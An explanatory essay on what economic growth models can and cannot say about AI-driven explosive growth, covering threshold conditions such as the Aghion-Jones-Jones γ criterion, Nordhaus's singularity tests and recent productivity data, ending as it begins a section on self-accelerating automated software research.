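# Conditions for explosive growth and dated forecasts: what economic models of AI can and cannot tell us

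## What a growth model can tell us: signs, thresholds and numbers

An economic growth model is a small set of equations that links an economy's output to its workers, capital and technology, and shows how these change over time. Economists built the standard models to account for the fairly steady growth of rich countries. More recently, some have added artificial intelligence to the same equations to work out what happens to growth if machines can do the work that has so far required people. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, standard models consistently produce explosive growth once AI can substitute for human labor in most or all tasks.

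That result is qualitative, consisting of a condition and what follows if it holds. The same models also produce numbers, such as a growth rate for the 2030s or the year in which output takes off. Producing a number requires much more knowledge than stating a condition, and often nobody has that extra knowledge. A very simple model can show this, though it takes a few concepts to set up.

### The parts of a growth model

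A production function gives the output that an economy gets from its inputs. The most common version, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labor, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital matters relative to labor. If α is one third, doubling capital alone raises output by about 26%, doubling labor alone raises it by about 59%, and doubling both doubles it. Adding capital for a fixed workforce therefore brings smaller and smaller gains.

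The remaining letter, A, stands for total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labor and capital:

A = Y / (K^α · L^(1−α))

If A doubles, the same workers with the same machines produce twice as much. Economists cannot observe A directly, so they calculate it as the part of output that the inputs don't account for. It therefore includes the effects of management, laws and measurement errors as well as technology.

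The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. For capital and labor it is

σ = (% change in K/L) / (% change in w/r)

where w is the wage and r the cost of using capital. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital and firms respond by using 2% more capital per worker, σ is 2. In the Cobb-Douglas function it is always 1. The difference this makes is enormous when one input becomes abundant. Take an economy with one unit of capital, one unit of labor, equal weights on the two and an output of 1, and raise capital to 100 while labor stays where it is. With σ at 2, output rises to about 30. With σ at 1 it rises to 10. With σ at one half it rises to 1.98, and no amount of capital, however large, can lift it past 2. Below 1, in other words, the scarce input holds back output. The same reasoning applies to tasks, some of which AI may do in vast quantities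 while people still have to do the others.

Finally, an idea production function describes how A itself grows. A bare version is

Ȧ = c · A^φ

The dot means "change per year", so Ȧ is the amount that research adds to A in a year. The constant c stands for research effort and its effectiveness. The exponent φ (phi) describes how the existing stock of ideas affects the discovery of new ones. If φ is above 0, earlier discoveries help later researchers, as the microscope helped biologists. If φ is below 0, earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries, so later ones find less for the same effort.

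### Three regimes from one equation

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is c · A^(φ−1). The sign of the exponent φ − 1 determines how this rate changes as A rises. If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls, though productivity still increases without limit. If φ equals 1, the growth rate stays at c. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises and A becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a finite-time singularity.

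The table starts all three economies at A = 1 with growth of 2% a year.

| φ | A after 50 years | A after 90 years | A after 100 years | Growth rate in year 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 100 | infinite | 20% |

A can become infinite in a hundred years because each doubling takes less time than the one before. With φ at 1.5, A first doubles after 29.3 years, again after another 20.7 and again after another 14.6, each interval being about 71% of the previous one. Infinitely many such intervals add up to exactly 100 years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the singularity is best read as a date by which the equation must already have stopped describing the economy.

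### Five kinds of result, and what each requires

The result that needs the fewest assumptions is a sign, the direction of an effect. If c goes up, A grows faster. This holds for every value of φ and hardly depends on the equation, since it follows from the assumption that more research effort yields more ideas.

A comparative static is the change in an outcome when one parameter changes and the others stay fixed. Sometimes a model gives only the sign of that change, and sometimes it also gives the size. For instance, doubling c halves the time A takes to get from any level to any higher one. The value of φ again makes no difference, because c multiplies the speed of the whole process. The functional form, meaning the exact shape of the equation, does matter. Suppose researchers duplicate some of one another's work, so that c rises less than in proportion to their number, and doubling their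 number makes discoveries only one and a half times as fast. Doubling the number of researchers then cuts the time by a third instead of a half.

The inequality φ > 1 is a threshold condition, which separates one lasting pattern of growth, or regime, from another. An economist can derive it without measuring φ, but applying it requires knowing whether the real φ is above or below 1. That is an empirical question, though a less demanding one than finding φ's value. The condition also depends on the functional form. It assumes that c is constant. If research effort instead grows at a steady rate n, growth in an economy with φ below 1 settles at n/(1 − φ) rather than slowing toward zero. If machines do the research, so that effort rises with A itself, growth can explode even with φ somewhat below 1. The full condition also depends on capital and the extent of automation.

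Once someone supplies values for the parameters and the starting point, the equation gives a conditional projection. The bottom row of the table is an example: *if* φ is 1.5, growth starts at 2% and c never changes, then A is a hundred times larger after 90 years. This result follows arithmetically from the premises, but it gives no reason to believe them.

A point forecast leaves out the conditions on which the result depends. With 2026 as the starting year, the same row gives the forecast "Productivity growth will pass 30% a year in 2119". Anyone who asserts this has to believe in the functional form, the value of φ, the starting growth rate and the constancy of c. If φ rises above 1 only when AI automates research, the forecaster also needs the date of automation, and an error of twenty years there moves the forecast by twenty years. An error in φ can move it further. The time to the singularity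 is 1/((φ − 1) · g), where g is the starting growth rate, so with growth of 2% it is 200 years for a φ of 1.25, 100 years for 1.5 and 50 years for 2. All three values are above the threshold, so an economist could be right that growth will explode and still be wrong about the date by 150 years.

But a numerical projection is sometimes safer than the qualitative result. Suppose two economies both start at 2% growth, but growth slows in one because φ is 0.99 and explodes in the other because φ is 1.01. After 100 years, A is 7.2 in the slowing economy and 7.5 in the explosive one, a gap too small to detect in real productivity data, and the singularity is 5,000 years from the start. Near the threshold, the regime is nearly impossible to establish and has almost no effect on the next century, while a numerical projection for the next few decades would be quite accurate under either value of φ.

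### What counts as explosive growth

Writers on AI define "explosive growth" differently. *Explosive growth from AI automation* defines it as growth about ten times faster than current rates. The review also cites Tom Davidson's 2021 report on AI and growth, which sets the threshold at growth in gross world product (the output of the whole world) of more than 30% a year. The two definitions agree if the world economy now grows at about 3% a year. But for a rich country that grows at 2%, ten times the current rate is 20%. Output doubles in 3.8 years at 20% growth, compared with 2.6 years at 30%.

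Both of these definitions specify a growth rate. Other writers use "explosive growth" to mean an acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising, or a singularity, in which it becomes infinite at a finite date. These four definitions give four different dates for the economy in the table with φ at 1.5. If capital and labor stay constant, its output grows at the same rate as A. Growth accelerates from the first day, reaches ten times its initial rate in year 90, passes 30% a little after year 93 and becomes infinite in year 100.

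An economy can meet one definition without meeting another. With φ equal to 1 and c equal to 0.35, it grows very fast forever but never accelerates. Robin Hanson's 2001 model is of roughly this type. As the review describes it, growth runs at 4.3% a year before the widespread use of machine intelligence and afterwards at about the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson put at 40%. That is well above Davidson's threshold, but growth only jumps from one finite rate to another. The economy with φ equal to 1.01 accelerates from the start and is heading towards a singularity, but its growth rate takes more than 4,600 years to reach 30%. If a new technology raised output by 35% within a single year and then had no further effect, growth would exceed 30% for that year and return to normal in the next. Whether this counts as explosive growth depends on how long the growth has to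 last, which a percentage threshold alone does not specify.

Davidson tentatively put the *probability* of explosive growth this century at 30%, conditional on developers building sufficiently advanced AI. This figure is easy to confuse with the 30% growth rate in the same report. Davidson arrived at it by judgment after looking at a range of growth models, and no single model produces it. Getting the unconditional probability requires multiplying it by the chance that such AI arrives in time.

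### Samuelson on signs

The division between qualitative and numerical results is much older than the economics of AI. The economist Paul Samuelson gave qualitative reasoning its standard form in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), using a method that Hands (2020) describes in *The Many Faces of Unification and Pluralism in Economics*. Samuelson began with a system of equations that describes an economy, a market or a firm in equilibrium, with as many equations as unknowns, and asked how the unknowns change when one parameter changes. Economists rarely know the functions in such a system. They may assume that a consumer has preferences of a certain general kind, for example, but they cannot write down the formula. So they cannot solve the equations, and can generally learn at most whether each unknown rises, falls or stays the same. Samuelson called this "a calculus of qualitative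 relations" and regarded its generality as a strength.

Even a sign does not come for free. As Hands stresses, the equilibrium equations alone usually leave it undetermined, and Samuelson had to bring in further information from one of two places. One was the assumption that somebody is maximizing something. Consider a firm that buys a quantity x of an input at price w and earns revenue R(x). Its profit is R(x) − wx, which is greatest where R′(x) = w, that is, where one more unit of the input brings in just what it costs. Differentiating this with respect to w gives

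dx/dw = 1 / R″(x)

At a (regular) maximum R″ must be negative, since otherwise the firm could do better by moving away from it. So the firm buys less of an input whose price rises. How much less depends on the size of R″, which the assumption of maximization does not tell us. *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson's Nobel lecture (1970), extended the result to a firm with ninety-nine inputs, where intuition fails but the sign still holds. The sign does not hold everywhere, and Samuelson recalled the example of poor Irish peasants who depend on potatoes. When potatoes become more expensive, the peasants become poorer still and may have to buy more of them.

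The other source of signs was stability. Unstable equilibria do not last, so economists seldom observe them and may assume that the equilibrium they are studying is stable. That assumption often determines the sign. Backhouse (2015), in *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis*, traces this argument to Samuelson's doctoral thesis of 1940. In *Foundations*, Samuelson called the link between stability and comparative statics the correspondence principle.

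An explosive economy has no stable equilibrium to return to, so a comparative static that holds for steady growth may have the wrong sign for explosive growth. In the formula for steady growth, n/(1 − φ), growth gets faster as φ rises toward 1. At a φ of 1.5, which is past the threshold, the formula gives a negative growth rate, although the economy's growth is actually rising without limit. The steady state still exists mathematically, but the economy moves away from it. Anyone who quotes a comparative static should therefore check that both of the situations it compares lie on the same side of the threshold.

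Signs alone also can't determine the direction of an effect that runs through opposing channels. Brouwer and Nijkamp (1986), in *Sign-Solvability Analysis with Qualitative and Quantitative Information*, tried to work out the signs of the effects in Lawrence Klein's 1950 model of the US economy. The model has six variables: consumption, investment, private wages, profits, national income and the capital stock. Higher income raises wages, which raises consumption and so income. But higher wages also reduce profits, which lowers consumption, and the signs don't determine which effect is stronger. Brouwer and Nijkamp then added some mild numerical information, for instance that wages make up between none and all of national income. This determined the signs of all but three of the thirty-six effects of one year's variables on the next year's. Klein's model is tiny by the standards of applied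 economics, so pure sign reasoning is unlikely to determine much in large models.

The same difficulty appears on a small scale in the idea production function. A larger stock of ideas may help researchers find more, but each percentage point of growth then requires a larger addition to the stock. Whether growth rises or falls on balance is a qualitative question, but we can answer it only if we know the value of φ.

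Backhouse describes how Samuelson also helped supervise a team in Washington during the Second World War that made numerical forecasts of consumer demand under different assumptions about the distribution of income. These were conditional projections in the sense used above. Samuelson regarded the sign of an effect as what one could prove before the data came in.

### Hayek on patterns

Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian-born economist and critic of central planning, thought that in many cases the data would never be available. He wrote about "pattern predictions" in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964) and made them the center of his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). In the lecture, he argued that the outcome of a market depends on how a very large number of people are connected and on what each of them happens to know. Averages cannot replace these facts, and no observer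 can collect them all. Hayek compared this to a ball game between players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result. A spectator who knows only the rules can predict only the kinds of moves the players will and won't make.

Hayek thought the great merit of algebra was that it can describe the general character of a pattern even when we don't know the numerical values. He objected when economists assumed that the same equations would let them calculate those values. He also complained about the publicity for *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, a group concerned with global problems, and about the media's silence on the experts who had criticized it.

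Hayek insisted that a pattern prediction can be falsified, and the growth equation partly supports him. With constant research effort, a φ above 1 rules out falling productivity growth. If effort stayed level for decades and growth declined, the claim that φ is above 1 would be refuted, even though it includes no date. In practice research effort does not stay level, and a defender of the claim can always say that c must have fallen. Testing even the pattern prediction then depends on how well c can be measured.

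Hayek's use of the argument has a more serious problem. The lecture's main target was the theory that governments can secure full employment by keeping up total spending. Hayek conceded that this was probably the only account of extensive unemployment with strong quantitative evidence behind it, but rejected it in favor of an explanation that nobody could test statistically. That may sometimes be the right choice, but a general license to prefer the unmeasured theory protects bad theories as well as good ones. A government deciding how large a tax or a safety net should be also needs some idea of magnitudes, even if economists can vouch only for pattern predictions, which Hayek admitted are "a second best".

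Hayek's pessimism may apply even to a model as small as Ȧ = cA^φ. The model has one variable and two parameters, far fewer than the millions of prices Hayek had in mind, and economists can at least try to estimate φ from past research and productivity. But *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, an essay on Hayek's methodology, distinguishes the problem of missing data from a problem of theory, in which a model leaves out so much that even complete data would not allow a precise prediction. Whether a single constant φ can describe research both before and after machines take it over is a question of theory, which even complete records from the centuries when people did the research cannot settle.

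## When growth becomes explosive: the Aghion, Jones and Jones conditions

The equation Ȧ = cA^φ holds research effort constant and does not distinguish between research done by people and research done by machines. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which circulated in 2017 and appeared as a book chapter in 2019, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled an economy in which machines gradually take over both the making of goods and the search for ideas. They used the model to derive the conditions under which growth explodes, but first they asked why two centuries of automation have not already made it explode.

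### Two centuries of automation without an explosion

Aghion, Jones and Jones started from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira. In the model, output requires many tasks, and people do each task until someone invents a machine for it, after which capital does it. If the tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, the exponent α on capital is the share of tasks that machines do. Output per person then grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of productivity. The 1 − α appears because better technology raises output, people invest part of the extra output, and the new capital raises output again.

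With g at 1%, Zeira's model predicts that a rise in α from one third to one half lifts growth from 1.5% to 2% a year and capital's share of national income from one third to one half. Neither increase occurred in the United States during most of the twentieth century, despite a great deal of automation. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years.

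Aghion and his co-authors therefore made tasks hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution below 1. If f is the share of tasks that machines do, output becomes

Y = A · [f^(1−ρ) · K^ρ + (1−f)^(1−ρ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

with ρ below 0. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of −1 gives an elasticity of one half. Automation now does two things at once. It spreads the existing machines over more tasks, and it concentrates the existing workers on fewer. Since the tasks that people still do are the ones that hold back output, the concentration of workers matters more in the long run. Automation has the same effect as making every worker more productive.

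If machines take over a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do each year, output grows in the long run at θ(1 − ρ)/(−ρ), which is 2θ for an elasticity of one half. With θ at 1%, growth settles at 2% a year, and it is still 2% after 300 years, when people do only 5% of the tasks. In such a simulation by Aghion and colleagues, capital's share of income levels off at about one third, because machine-made goods become so cheap that people don't spend a larger share of their income on them.

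So steady growth is compatible with automation that never stops, but the result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. Once a machine does a task, it never gets better at it. Aghion and colleagues thought this too extreme, since machines do improve, as when the plow gave way to the tractor and the tractor to the combine harvester. In another simulation, they let A grow at 2% a year and had automation proceed at exactly the pace that keeps capital's share constant. Growth then accelerated for 150 years.

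The same reasoning applies to research. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on the fewer and fewer tasks that remain. In the earlier formula for steady growth, n/(1 − φ), n was the growth of research effort. Automation adds a second term to n. If it raises effective research effort by 2% a year, productivity growth rises by 2 percentage points when φ is 0, but by only two thirds of a point when φ is −2. In both cases growth is permanently faster but not explosive.

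### What "singularity" means in the model

Growth becomes explosive when machines do all the work in one part of the economy. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion that often go by the same name. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is the finite-time singularity described in the previous section. They note that the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of about 2045 seems to refer to Type I, and that the computer scientist Vernor Vinge seems to have predicted Type II.

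Type I follows if machines do every task in the making of goods. Output is then Y = AK, with no labor in it, and its growth rate is

g + sA − δ

where s is the share of output that people invest and δ the rate at which capital wears out. Take a productivity growth rate g of 1%, an investment share of 20%, depreciation of 5% and an initial A of 0.4. Output grows at 4% a year. Seventy years later A has doubled and output grows at 12%, and after another seventy years it grows at 28%. Progress in technology is no faster than before. Growth accelerates because machines now produce more machines, and each generation produces them more efficiently.

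Type II can follow if machines do all the research, even if people still make all the goods. The idea production function is then Ȧ = K · A^φ. A larger stock of ideas raises output, which pays for more capital, which produces more ideas. If capital rises in line with A, the equation becomes Ȧ = A^(1+φ), and growth explodes whenever φ is above 0. If a constant number of people do the research instead, φ has to be above 1.

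### Explosion with people still at work

The result of most practical interest concerns an economy in which machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest. It has three equations:

Y = A^σ · K^α · L^(1−α)

K̇ = sY − δK

Ȧ = K^β · S^λ · A^φ

In this section, σ is the exponent on A and sets how strongly ideas raise output, whereas the previous section used σ for the elasticity of substitution. As in Zeira's model, α is the share of goods tasks that machines do, and β is the share of research tasks they do. S is the number of researchers, and λ allows for duplication among them. Both L and S stay constant.

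A short derivation assumes that capital stays proportional to output, so that K = κY for some constant κ. Putting the production function in place of Y gives

K^(1−α) = κ · A^σ · L^(1−α)

and therefore

K = constant · A^(σ/(1−α))

With σ at 1 and α at one third, a 1% increase in ideas eventually leads to 1.5% more capital. Putting this expression for K into the idea production function gives

Ȧ = constant · A^(φ + σβ/(1−α))

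This is the simple equation Ȧ = cA^φ again, with a larger exponent, and it explodes if the exponent is above 1. The condition is φ + σβ/(1−α) > 1. For φ below 1, subtracting φ from both sides and dividing by 1 − φ gives the form that Aghion and colleagues use:

γ = σβ / [(1 − α)(1 − φ)] > 1

(If φ is already above 1, growth explodes with no help from capital, and γ is no longer the right test.)

Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, describes γ as the gain of a feedback loop. The factor σ/(1−α) measures how much extra capital comes from extra ideas, and β/(1−φ) measures how many extra ideas come from extra capital. If γ is 0.5, a 1% increase in ideas leads to a further increase of 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the effect dies out. If γ is 1.2, each further increase is larger than the one before.

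The short derivation assumes that capital keeps pace with output, but it can't when growth accelerates, because people have to build it out of each year's savings. The 2017 paper gave a proof without this assumption, but the last step was wrong. With α, β and φ all at one half and σ at 0.6, for instance, the inequalities show only that the square of the growth rate exceeds A^(−0.9), but the conclusion requires it to exceed A^0.2. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, spotted the mistake and supplied a correct proof. In December 2025 Jones gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which found a shorter one.

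That proof replaces the two stocks with a = A^(1−φ) and k = K^(1−α), which removes the diminishing returns of each stock to itself. Apart from depreciation, ȧ is then proportional to k^m and k̇ to a^n, with m = β/(1−α) and n = σ/(1−φ). Combining the two shows that ȧ eventually rises at least in proportion to a^η, where

η = m(n + 1)/(m + 1)

This exponent is above 1 exactly when γ, which equals mn, is above 1. Depreciation doesn't change the threshold, because it grows only in proportion to k, while the term that increases k grows faster than that. The condition therefore holds even without its original proof.

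Assuming that capital stays proportional to output doesn't change the threshold for explosive growth, but it can move the predicted date of the singularity by more than two centuries. In one example economy, σ is 1, φ is −2, and α and β are both 0.8, which makes γ 1.33. Productivity initially grows at 1% a year, capital and output initially grow at 5%, and capital wears out at 5% a year. If capital stays proportional to output, the singularity arrives after 100 years. Solving the full equations numerically, with the same parameters and starting point, gives output growth of about 7.5% in year 100 and a singularity after about 325 years.

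### How much automation the condition requires

When σ = 1, the condition becomes β > (1 − α)(1 − φ). To meet it, machines must perform more than the share of research tasks given in the table.

| Share of goods tasks done by machines (α) | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Machines cannot do more than all of the research, so β cannot exceed 1. If α is one third, roughly capital's traditional share of income, and φ is 0, growth explodes when machines do more than two thirds of the research. If φ is −2 and α is still one third, no amount of research automation is enough. At that φ, an explosion is possible only if machines do more than two thirds of the goods tasks. If they do 80% of those tasks, they must also do more than 60% of the research.

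Automating goods production can therefore make up for a low φ, but automating research may not be able to. As α approaches 1, the required β falls to zero for any φ. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion in the revised version of *Economic growth under transformative AI*, their survey of such models. They find that full automation of production alone robustly raises growth by a large amount, whereas automating research speeds up the transformation but may not bring it about by itself.

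All the numbers in the table depend on the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. Aghion and colleagues show that if the elasticity is lower, the remaining human tasks hold everything back and growth does not explode until machines do every task. If it is higher, researchers are not essential, and ordinary capital accumulation can make growth explode without any further automation. The condition γ > 1 is thus exact, but only on the boundary between two very different cases. Bottlenecks of the first sort are the subject of later work by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

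Another objection is that AI could remove the incentive to innovate. The appendix to the 2017 paper describes an economy in which each new product displaces the last, and each innovation has a first step that machines can do and a second that needs people. If AI makes the first step instantaneous, new products displace one another so quickly that nobody profits from the human step, so people stop doing it and growth tapers off. The three equations behind γ leave this out because they treat the number of researchers as given.

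Aghion, Jones and Jones give no date for any of these events. They write that they "speculate" about how AI may affect growth and that their main aim is to help shape a research agenda. Any date would depend on the pace of automation, and they say that economists don't know enough to choose among the possible assumptions about it. Trammell and Korinek likewise set out to survey possibilities "instead of attempting to predict the future".

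### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Which column of the table applies depends on φ, and economists estimate it from the history of research done by people. If S researchers produce ideas according to Ȧ = S^λ · A^φ, and both research effort and productivity grow steadily, then

1 − φ = λ · (growth of research effort) / (growth of productivity)

Suppose λ is 1. If research effort has to grow at the same rate as productivity to keep productivity growth steady, φ is 0. If it has to grow three times as fast, φ is −2. If productivity can grow steadily with no growth in research effort, φ is 1.

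Aghion and colleagues judged that innovation has on average been getting harder, which is consistent with a low φ. They cited, among other evidence, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb argued that steady progress has required ever more research effort, even progress in how efficiently firms make particular goods.

The focus on particular goods was meant to rule out a rival explanation. Research effort has grown in the economy as a whole, but so has the number of products. If the extra researchers all went into new products, effort per product might have stayed constant, and each product could have improved at a steady rate without ideas getting harder to find. If effort has grown even within a single line of products, that explanation seems to fail.

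Trammell disagrees, pointing out in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that when a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may drop it for a new one with more room for improvement. Each product would then need rising effort for the same progress, but the economy as a whole might not. Studies of individual products therefore cannot settle how high φ is, though this argument doesn't show that it is high. Trammell also worries that people in the effective altruism community, himself included, have relied too heavily on the view that φ is below 1, partly because its main proponent, Jones, happens to share their interest in AI.

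Duplication among researchers, which puts λ below 1, complicates the estimate in a different way, though less than one might expect. With λ at one half and research effort growing three times as fast as productivity, φ comes out at −0.5 instead of −2, which looks much better for an explosion. But machines that do research may duplicate one another's work too. If the same λ applies to them, the effect of capital on research shrinks by the same factor, and λ cancels out of the condition. Machines must then do a share of research tasks greater than

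(1 − α) × (growth of research effort) / (growth of productivity)

With α at one third and a ratio of 3, this is again 2 for any value of λ. The historical ratio of research effort to progress matters more than the value of φ that an economist infers from it.

All of this evidence comes from human researchers, and whether it carries over to machines depends on why ideas have become harder to find. One explanation is the burden of knowledge, which means that each generation of researchers must learn more before it can add anything. An AI that can absorb much more of the literature than any person might escape that burden, and φ would rise. The other explanation is that researchers have already found the easiest ideas. In that case, as Aghion and colleagues argue, an AI faces the same depleted pool as everybody else. Probably both are true to some extent, and data on past productivity cannot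 separate them. (Estimates for research on software, where progress has been much faster, raise the same issue.)

### Nordhaus's tests

The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in 2018, took a more empirical approach. He asked what an approaching explosion would look like in national statistics, rather than estimating whether the economy satisfies a condition. He gave a first answer in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), which he revised in 2017 and published in 2021.

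In Nordhaus's model, labor works with "information capital", whose productivity rises at an assumed constant rate h. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, firms shift increasingly toward the input that is improving fastest. Capital's share of income approaches 100%, output becomes proportional to effective capital, and growth takes the form h + (a term that rises exponentially) − δ. This is the same mechanism as in the Y = AK economy, so Nordhaus's Singularity is a Type I explosion. If the elasticity is below 1, capital's share falls toward zero and faster computers eventually make no difference to growth. When Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital productivity rising by 10% a year, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. His working definition of the Singularity is the time when growth passes 20% a year.

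The table lists the six tests in Nordhaus's 2017 revision, which used US data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Extrapolated date |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1 | Ambiguous | none |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative | none |
| Rising share of capital in national income | Positive | about 2100, plus or minus 20 years |
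| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative | none |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive | more than 100 years away |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology, as a check on mismeasurement | Negative | none |

The elasticity estimates were close to 1 and could not reliably distinguish the explosive case from the stagnant one. Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s, and total factor productivity rose by only 1% a year between 2000 and 2014. Private capital had been shrinking relative to output since 1960, by 0.2% a year in the most recent period. Intellectual property had grown from 4.6% of private capital in 1990 to 6.4% in 2012, but the share of computers had fallen from 0.7% to 0.5%. The mismeasurement test addressed the argument that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. Nordhaus reasoned that if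 firms were getting much better technology than the statistics record, productivity should have risen quickly in the industries that use that technology, but it had not.

The 2015 version used seven tests, with wages, the price of capital goods and consumer spending in place of the elasticity and mismeasurement tests. Five came out negative and two positive, so the overall verdict doesn't depend on the exact choice of tests. But several of the tests measure much the same thing. A participant in an online discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, grouped the evidence into two points, that productivity isn't accelerating and that the trends in capital would take a century or more to matter.

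### What the extrapolated dates are worth

Nordhaus gets his date of 2100 by extrapolating the rise in capital's share of income. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when that share passes 80%. The actual share was about 40% and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, so it would need another 85 years or so. (He rounds this to "100 years" in his summary table, with the same margin.) At the trend since 1990, about 0.2 points a year, it would take around 200 years.

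The straight line also doesn't match the simulation behind it, in which capital accumulates faster and faster and its share of income does not rise by a fixed number of points each year. A date from a constant trend is useful as an estimate of when the Singularity would come if the process stayed as slow as it was between 2000 and 2015, but someone who expects AI to speed up the process has no reason to accept it.

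On the same trend, the date when the economy meets the γ condition depends heavily on φ. If σ is 1, φ is −2 and machines do all the research, growth can explode once capital's share passes two thirds, which would happen in the early 2070s if the post-2000 trend continued. If φ is 0 instead, today's capital share is already high enough, so the economy passes the threshold as soon as machines do all the research. Neither date is a forecast, and growth may take centuries to explode after the economy crosses the threshold.

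Nordhaus called the projection of capital's share "clearly a primitive exercise" and the 2015 paper "not a tract for or against Singularity". In the introduction to the published article (2021), he describes the finding that the Singularity is not near as tentative and presents the tests as a source of early warnings. He did defend the direction of the evidence and the usefulness of continuing to check it. The evidence already needed checking when the article was published, because half of the files in its data archive date from 2014 and the rest from between 2016 and 2020.

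The tests may not give a warning in time. In the simulation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, growth accelerates for 150 years while capital's share stays constant, so one of Nordhaus's central indicators would have missed the acceleration. The elasticity test has a similar problem. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy that reaches a finite-time singularity because firms accumulate data along with capital, and each makes the other more productive. Capital and labor can be complements at first and become effectively substitutable only later, as data improves the machines. An economist who measured the elasticity early would then find it below 1 and wrongly rule out an explosion.

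### The indicators in 2025 and 2026

The productivity figures have improved, but estimates differ on how much. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, against an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He interpreted this as the start of a "harvest phase" after years of investment in AI, but said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm it. The Economist estimated only about 1.9%, in an article that The Nightly carried as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. The long-run average is about 2%, so growth in 2025 was above average by Brynjolfsson's estimate and close to average by The Economist's.

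Even the higher figure may have little to do with technology. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares the period up to 2025 with 2013–2019. Output grew at about the same pace in both periods, but annual growth in labor input was about 1.3 percentage points lower in the later one. That alone raises annual growth in output per hour by about 1.3 points. The slowdown in labor input could mean that AI is replacing workers, or that firms are cutting hours they no longer needed after the pandemic disrupted their operations. Output growth has not accelerated so far, as it does in the explosive models.

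The information-capital indicator probably has the strongest case for an upward revision. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. The Economist's article cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025 came from spending on data centers and related capital. If that spending continues, a constant trend from 1960–2012 is no longer a sensible basis for a date. But an investment boom shows only that firms expect AI to be productive, and it would look the same for a few years if they turned out to be wrong.

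CSIS found, however, that total capital input grew more slowly than in 2013–2019, which is hard to reconcile with a rapid replacement of workers by machines. Large recent investments may take time to show up in this measure, since one year's spending adds little to a stock built up over decades. On capital's share of income, the economist Dean Baker notes in *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data* that US profits are near a record share of GDP. But profits are only one part of capital income, and their high level is compatible with the slow upward trend that Nordhaus had already found.

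*Tracking the economic singularity*, from Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab, follows Nordhaus's six indicators over time, as he had in mind, and adds fixed rules for when each counts as evidence of a takeoff. The lab cautions that its indicators are consistent with explosive growth but don't prove it is coming. Its description of a takeoff also includes a rising capital share of research costs, which Nordhaus's tests leave out. This share corresponds to β in the γ condition. With φ at 0 and α at one third, growth would become explosive when β passed two thirds. Because research is a small part of the economy, that could happen with hardly any immediate change in capital's share of national income.

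## Whether automated software research speeds itself up

The γ condition describes a whole economy, where people must build new machines out of each year's savings. AI research contains a feedback loop that could run much faster. A company that makes its AI software twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of its AI on the chips it already owns. If those copies do its software research, they can start on the next improvement at once. In the simplest model, only two parameters determine whether the loop speeds up or slows down, but published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold between the two outcomes.

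### The condition

Let S be software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do. (In the γ condition, S was the number of researchers.) Research raises S according to the idea production function from before:

Ṡ = c · E^λ · S^φ

E is research effort. As before, λ allows for duplication among researchers, and φ describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the company buys no more hardware. Effort is then proportional to S, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Putting S in place of E and dividing both sides by S gives

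growth rate of S = constant · S^(λ − (1 − φ))

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than 1 − φ. For φ below 1, that means

r = λ / (1 − φ) > 1

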